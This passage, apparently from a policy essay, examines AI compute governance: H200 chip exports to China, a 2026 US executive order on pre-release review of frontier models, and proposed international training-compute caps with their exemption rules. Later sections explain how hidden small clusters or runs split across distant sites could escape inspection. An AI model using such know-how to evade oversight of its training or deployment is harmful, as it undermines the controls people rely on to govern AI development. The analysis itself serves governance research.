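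Democrats in Congress called the H200 decision a huge mistake that would help China's military and economy. They have reason to worry, because BIS cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, as Engadget reported in May. At full rated speed, 75,000 H200s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days, although real training runs are slower.

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). BIS was licensing more buyers at the time (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The House committee's records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many arrived later.

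The Chinese government caused much of the delay. In January officials reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Washington's 25% cut also made the exception harder to use. According to Engadget, the chips have to pass through US territory for Washington to collect the money legally, which made Beijing worry about hidden vulnerabilities.

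China allowed its first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allows each company up to about 100,000 chips, but that the companies must keep most of them outside the mainland. Chinese companies can train models in data centres abroad, so the chips that enter the mainland are only part of what the licences give them.

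These events weaken the government's argument about dependence, since Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese chips even when American ones were available. James thinks the H200 came too late for Nvidia to regain the market. But these events don't show that the original ceiling worked. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, which suggests that the controls held it back. But the controls also gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Measuring the net effect would require knowing how China's AI and chip industries would have grown without the controls.

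### American reviews of new models

In 2026 the US government also considered a limit based on what models can do. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and an early draft would have required government review before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May Trump declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model.

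The limit was loosened before it applied to anyone. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, asks for up to 30 days and lets companies refuse. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

For the review, government agencies design a secret test of how well models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer then gives the government access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) points out that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences or clearance. The order therefore gives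 the government no power to stop a release, even if a model does alarmingly well on the test.

In August an official said that the detailed framework was final (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026)), but the White House had still not published it in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Keeping the test secret makes some sense, because a public list of the most dangerous hacking skills could help attackers. But it also means outsiders won't know if the NSA raises the threshold after a developer complains.

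Companies may find the review harder to refuse than the order suggests. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) warns that taking part could become an unofficial requirement for federal contractors. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

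## Proposed international compute caps and who could grant exceptions

No government has agreed to ban training above a certain amount of compute. The European threshold only adds duties for developers who cross it, and American export rules only control the sale of chips. Several researchers and campaigners have drafted global caps, and they had to decide who could change the limit and who could exempt a developer from it.

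### The numbers

The strictest proposed cap on training compute is 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a ban above that level and regulation above 10²¹. Scher and colleagues proposed the same ban in 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times as much. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives 10²⁵ as an example of an initial cap. The loosest cap, 10²⁷, comes from Anthony Aguirre's chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), and was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote it. Aguirre would also limit finished models to 10²⁰ operations a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

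| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues | *Toward a Global Regime* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of older models | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| Lower line (FLOP) | 10²¹, regulation | 10²², approval and monitoring | – | 10²⁵, reporting |
| Who may change the cap | A new international agency, with yearly reviews by members | A technical body, unless the US or China vetoes the change | Regulators, advised by a panel of experts | An international agency, after discussion with members |
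| Runs above the cap | None until the agency lifts it | Exemptions from the technical body, subject to the same vetoes | Up to whoever licenses the chips | None until the agency raises it for everyone |
| If members disagree | They negotiate | The old number stands | Left to other work | Members negotiate limits through the agency |
| Leaving | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and loss of large chip clusters | Left to other work | No notice period; non-members face export controls on chips |

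*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends a treaty based on a compute threshold instead of a ban.

Even campaigners have raised their proposed caps. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and several colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list its ban as starting at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the 10²⁴ in Miotti's treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty's cap would have banned training at a scale that was already common.

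### Who could let a run past the cap

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed proposal for who could change a compute cap. Their treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Other countries would have no vote on the cap. A technical body could change the cap, but either Council member could veto the change. In an emergency, the technical body's head could change the cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

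The technical body could also exempt whole kinds of work, again subject to veto. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else that the head of the body considers safe. That last category is as loose as the "exceptional circumstances" in the skipjack rule. The vetoes would stop an exemption that helped only one of the two countries, but they would be less effective if each country agreed to let the other's exemption through. Washington and Beijing already bargain over licences for American chips.

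A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would first have to show the technical body its training code and data, and the body could refuse the run if it got too little access. The applicant would therefore bear the burden of proof, as applicants did for methyl bromide.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A surprise inspection would need the consent of both Council members, so either could block one on its own territory. If a member had credible evidence of a serious violation, the draft would let it act alone, with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes, and would ask other members not to retaliate. The Council would judge afterwards whether the action had been necessary. A small country might take the threat of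 attack seriously, but it is harder to believe that either nuclear power would bomb the other's data centres over a training run.

A country that left would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during its year of notice, and other members could still act against it afterwards. These barriers are much higher than any Japan faced when it gave notice under the naval treaty in 1934. But a government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest that a treaty could add stronger barriers, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

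Aguirre's plan has no exemptions for single projects. The agency could raise the cap only if doing so were safe, and he suggests provable safety guarantees as the standard. However, the initial US pause has an exception. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the US government asks companies to stop any run above 10²⁷ and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. This is a competitor clause at the national level, and the government that wanted to lift the pause would also decide whether other countries had done enough.

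Later, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Several governments could hold the keys, and the voting rule for an exception, such as three out of five having to sign, would then be built into the hardware.

*Toward a Global Regime* describes a similar licence that works offline. Each chip would have a compute budget and would stop or slow down sharply when that budget ran out, until an authority renewed the licence. Anyone who wanted more compute would therefore need a new decision, which is a stricter default than that of any fishery limit described earlier, although the authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times. Companies could add the licences to existing chips within about a year through a software update, but a determined government might forge them.

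*A Narrow Path* would have the compute provider or the developer shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that these companies might be slow to act because a shutdown would be costly for them. The reader suggested giving the emergency switch to the regulator and letting companies sue if the regulator used it needlessly.

### Whether to exempt a joint laboratory

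*A Narrow Path* would concentrate the most advanced AI development in one international laboratory, called GUARD. Aguirre says he would endorse this too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

The best argument for a joint laboratory is that it would give countries more reason to keep the cap. In the repeated game described earlier, a country that gains 3 a year from restraint will break the cap for a lead worth 20 unless it gives next year's gains a weight of at least 0.89. If a share in the laboratory's results raised its yearly gain from 3 to 6, the minimum weight would fall to 14 ÷ 19, or about 0.74. The laboratory's research might also show whether larger models can be made safe, and without that evidence members would have little basis for raising the cap.

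The best argument against exempting a joint laboratory is that the model would be dangerous whoever trained it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". A joint laboratory could therefore build the system the cap is meant to prevent. It could also weaken the cap for everyone else. If its researchers found a method that needed a tenth of the compute and the method leaked, any country could use it without exceeding the cap.

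The two sides disagree partly about timing. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting their ban, after years of success in alignment research. *A Narrow Path* would rely on its laboratory much earlier. If the laboratory comes first, the members need someone outside it who can refuse a training run. No committee had to approve the amounts of methyl bromide used under the quarantine exemption, and that use hardly fell.

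### Why a fixed cap loosens

A compute cap limits what developers put into a model, and they keep getting more out of the same amount. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given level of ability had been falling about threefold a year. A developer who stays within a cap *C* can therefore build, *t* years after signing, what would have taken *C* × 3ᵗ at the start. The cap is ten times looser when 3ᵗ reaches 10:

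*t* = log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

About 2.1 years after signing, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows capabilities that took 10²⁵ FLOP at signing. After 6.3 years it allows capabilities that took 10²⁷, so the gap between the strictest and loosest proposals equals about six years of progress.

The rate is uncertain. The estimate cited earlier, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, implies about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap would take 2.5 years rather than 2.1 to become ten times looser. But the threefold figure dates from before AI companies had to ask whether their models were speeding up AI research. If each year now brought two years of progress at the older rate, the fall would be ninefold a year, and a cap would be ten times looser after about 13 months.

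To keep a cap equally strict at the threefold rate, members would have to cut it by two thirds every year. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take to reach each cap. It uses their assumption that the chips run at half their full speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Years after signing | Equally strict cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
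|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After about four years, the ban's threshold would have fallen almost to 10²², the level below which the draft requires no approval. An unmonitored cluster could then exceed that threshold in little more than a week.

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI more efficient to train. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues still expect some progress, so the technical body would test models trained under the cap to see how capable a model can now be for a given amount of compute. Members would use the results when deciding on the cap, much as the tuna formula uses gene-tagging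 data.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would have taken nearly two years at the usual pace. A schedule of equal yearly cuts to the cap would fall behind after such a discovery, and members would have to negotiate an extra cut when developers had just found a valuable new use for the compute.

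Scher and colleagues say their consensus rule would protect the treaty from pressure to weaken it, and it would prevent one country from raising the cap alone. But an unchanged cap becomes looser each year, so either country could loosen it by refusing to lower it. Their draft calls for a review conference every three years, and a cap left unchanged between two conferences would become 27 times looser.

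Members could instead write a yearly cut into the treaty and require unanimity to cancel it, so that disagreement would keep the limit tight. If they overestimated the pace of progress, the cap would become stricter than they intended, and they would have to agree on a correction. *Toward a Global Regime* suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This resembles a harvest control rule because measurements would determine the threshold, but the paper doesn't specify which tests to use.

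### What inspectors can measure now

New chips are fairly easy to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors could therefore track each chip from a small number of factories and halt production if they lost track of any.

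Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. Joshua Clymer's classifier detected every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000-H100 figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

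How much this matters depends on the cap. The table below scales up the 16-chip figure from Scher and colleagues and assumes that larger clusters are equally efficient, which somewhat overstates their performance.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years | Almost none |
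| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years | Poor |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Good, unless someone deliberately hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | Very good, though not certain |

Today's detection methods suit a 10²⁷ cap fairly well, because a cluster small enough to escape notice would need decades to exceed it. Satellite monitoring would not work for the 10²⁴ cap, since a cluster in a shipping container could exceed it in four months. Enforcement would have to rely on sales records, whistleblowers and searches by national police. Scher and colleagues accept that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be very difficult. The caps that would prevent the most are therefore the hardest to check. Even the loosest cap gradually becomes harder to check as it is lowered to keep pace with better algorithms.

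Inspectors have more ways to check a declared site. They can watch the chips with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that built-in mechanisms for checking remotely are two to five years away, so until then inspectors would need to be on site. If they still couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, they could cut its power, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as reliable even in the worst case.

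Developers might also split one run across several small sites. *Toward a Global Regime* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers trained models across distant sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got similar results. An inspector who saw only one site might find nothing over the limit.

### How far the fishery lessons carry over

In the fishery cases, measured catch and settled shares seemed to matter most. It also helped to have a default limit that stayed in force, a burden of proof on applicants for exceptions, and real penalties for exceeding the limit. Compute can be measured well, at least at large sites, because developers plan training runs in advance and chips have serial numbers.

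A compute cap also avoids the problem that ruined the Indian Ocean's skipjack catch limit, which was that no single country was responsible for keeping it. The cap applies to each training run, so there is no total to divide among countries, and inspectors who find a breach know who committed it.

Unequal starting positions could still cause trouble, just as unequal limits led Japan to leave the naval treaty. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, people could keep using models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP before the treaty, but not train new ones. Countries that already had such models would keep them, much as fleets with long catch histories want to keep their quotas. Many of the models are free to download, which reduces the inequality but doesn't remove it.

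The small number of parties also helps. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Two governments could therefore agree on a cap much more easily than the members of a tuna commission could, and would then have a little time to bring in other countries.

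Repeated cuts to a compute cap would be a new test, since the southern bluefin formula has never required its members to catch less. But cutting a compute cap takes away less than cutting a fishing quota. Boats that lose a third of their quota land a third less fish, while developers whose cap falls only as fast as their algorithms become more efficient can still build models as good as last year's. They give up only the improvement, which is closer to what the bluefin countries accepted when they took a smaller increase than their data indicated.

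Feedback on AI compute caps would be much worse than feedback on fishing limits. Fishery scientists re-estimate a stock every few years, so they can see it grow when a limit is too strict. Tests of models can show how much ability a given amount of compute produces, but nobody knows how much ability is too much. Years without a disaster would follow both a cap set far too low and a cap that had just prevented one, so people who wanted to loosen the cap could cite those years as evidence in either case.

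Mistakes with AI are also harder to undo than mistakes in fisheries. Southern bluefin has been recovering since 2010, and the skipjack stock survived years of catches above its limit. But once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and Scher and colleagues think that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone. If they are right, a level of compliance that would be excellent in a fishery is not enough. The bluefin countries restrict increases and cuts equally, but cuts to a compute cap should be easier to make than increases. A cap that is too strict delays progress by some years, while one that is too loose may do much more harm.

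The most serious difference between fishing limits and compute caps is how much a party can gain by breaking them first. A fleet that overfishes gets more fish for a few years, while a country that broke a compute cap might gain a lasting military or economic lead. In the repeated game, a large enough lead makes breaking the cap worthwhile however much the country values future payoffs.

Scher and colleagues reply that this lead is an illusion, because a race to superintelligence would end badly for the winner too. The country in the earlier example, which gives next year's gains a weight of 0.8, keeps the cap as long as breaking it brings an immediate gain of no more than 11. Suppose its government expects a 10% chance that the race ends in catastrophe and a 90% chance of a lead worth 20. The expected gain is 18 minus a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, so the government keeps the cap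 if it puts that loss at 70 or more. If it expects only a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of the lead, it keeps the cap only if it puts the loss at 880 or more.

Whether a government keeps the cap could therefore depend on its estimate of the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one. Several years without incident could lower a government's estimate from 10% to 1%, even if the cap prevented incidents.
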